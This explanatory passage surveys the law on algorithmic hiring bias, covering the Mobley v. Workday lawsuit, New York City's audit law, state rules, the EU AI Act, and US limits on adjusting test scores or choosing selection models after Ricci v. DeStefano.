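The most important private case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

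Workday is not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether it could be liable. In 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. In June 2026 it refused to dismiss the hiring discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The judge also doubted Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws don't apply, calling it "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). These rulings allow the case to proceed but don't establish that the software discriminates.

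The age claim relies on a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2005, but employers can defend themselves by showing they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that only employees, not applicants, can bring such claims. Their decisions do not bind the court in California hearing the case.

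Shared software makes a biased policy more harmful. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of success at each of 50 employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. If they all use the same policy and it gives the same answer each time, the chance remains 10%. Workday's customers set their own requirements, so their decisions fall somewhere between these two cases.

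### Cities and states

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates rate ratios for sex, for race and for combinations of the two, which show how close the action rates are to equal. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

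Few employers appear to comply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

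California applies its existing employment law to automated systems. Under rules in force since October 2025, employers must keep the systems' data for four years, and a court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as proxies for protected groups.

Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024, covering jobs and loans. It would have required companies to assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that focuses on notice, explanation and human review. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

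### The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that filter job applications, evaluate job candidates or assess people's creditworthiness are classed as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine the training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers and lenders that use the systems must tell applicants about them and assign trained staff to oversee them. Lenders must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

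These duties require companies to look for bias and deal with it, but not to equalize action rates. The act leaves the definition of unlawful discrimination to Europe's equality laws. It also makes testing easier by letting providers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to December 2, 2027.

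### Adjusting scores and choosing models

Separate cut-offs are usually the most accurate way to equalise rates, but American employers may not use them to equalise test results. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race norming, which the US Employment Service had used in the 1980s to report job seekers' aptitude test results as percentiles within their own racial group. Bearth and colleagues' rank adjustment applies the same within-group ranking to covariates.

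It isn't settled whether every program that scores CVs counts as an employment test. But an employer that moved the cut-off for women would also be treating individual applicants differently because of sex, which Title VII generally forbids. EEOC guidelines from 1979 gave employers some protection for voluntary measures of this kind, but the EEOC withdrew the guidelines in July 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer rely on them as a defence.

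The ban on adjusting scores doesn't cover age, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age law allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones. Some states also protect younger workers.

The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* extended the problem from changing scores to discarding them. New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters exams for promotion. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and candidates who had done well sued.

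The Court ruled for them. An employer may take such a step because of race only if it has a strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates wasn't enough, because the city had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

An employer that finds a gap after its model has ranked the applicants is in a similar position. If it reruns the selection with another model because too few women succeeded, the men who lose their places can argue that the employer took those places away because of their sex.

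According to the legal scholar Pauline Kim and others, choosing the model before anyone applies is different. No applicant has a result to lose yet, and the employer will judge everyone by the same rule. *Ricci* supports this view, since the Court said that employers may consider in advance how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. Suppose two blind models predict job performance equally well. One relies on unbroken employment and the other on a work sample, and the work-sample model selects more women. A man whom that model rejects can't say he would have been selected as a woman with the same application.

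The Office of Legal Counsel challenges this distinction in its opinion, arguing that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination if they are "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". A broad reading would bar employers from choosing a model because its gap is smaller, no matter when they make the choice. But Title VII penalises employers for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, a rule the Office accepts. An employer can hardly adopt such an alternative deliberately without comparing the effects of different practices.

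The argument for choosing a model in advance is strongest when the models perform equally well and the preferred one more plausibly measures what the job requires. It is weaker if the employer chooses criteria to select certain people rather than to measure what the job requires. This happens if the employer keeps searching until a model produces a fixed share of women, or trains a gender-blind model that rewards irrelevant signs of gender, such as long hair.
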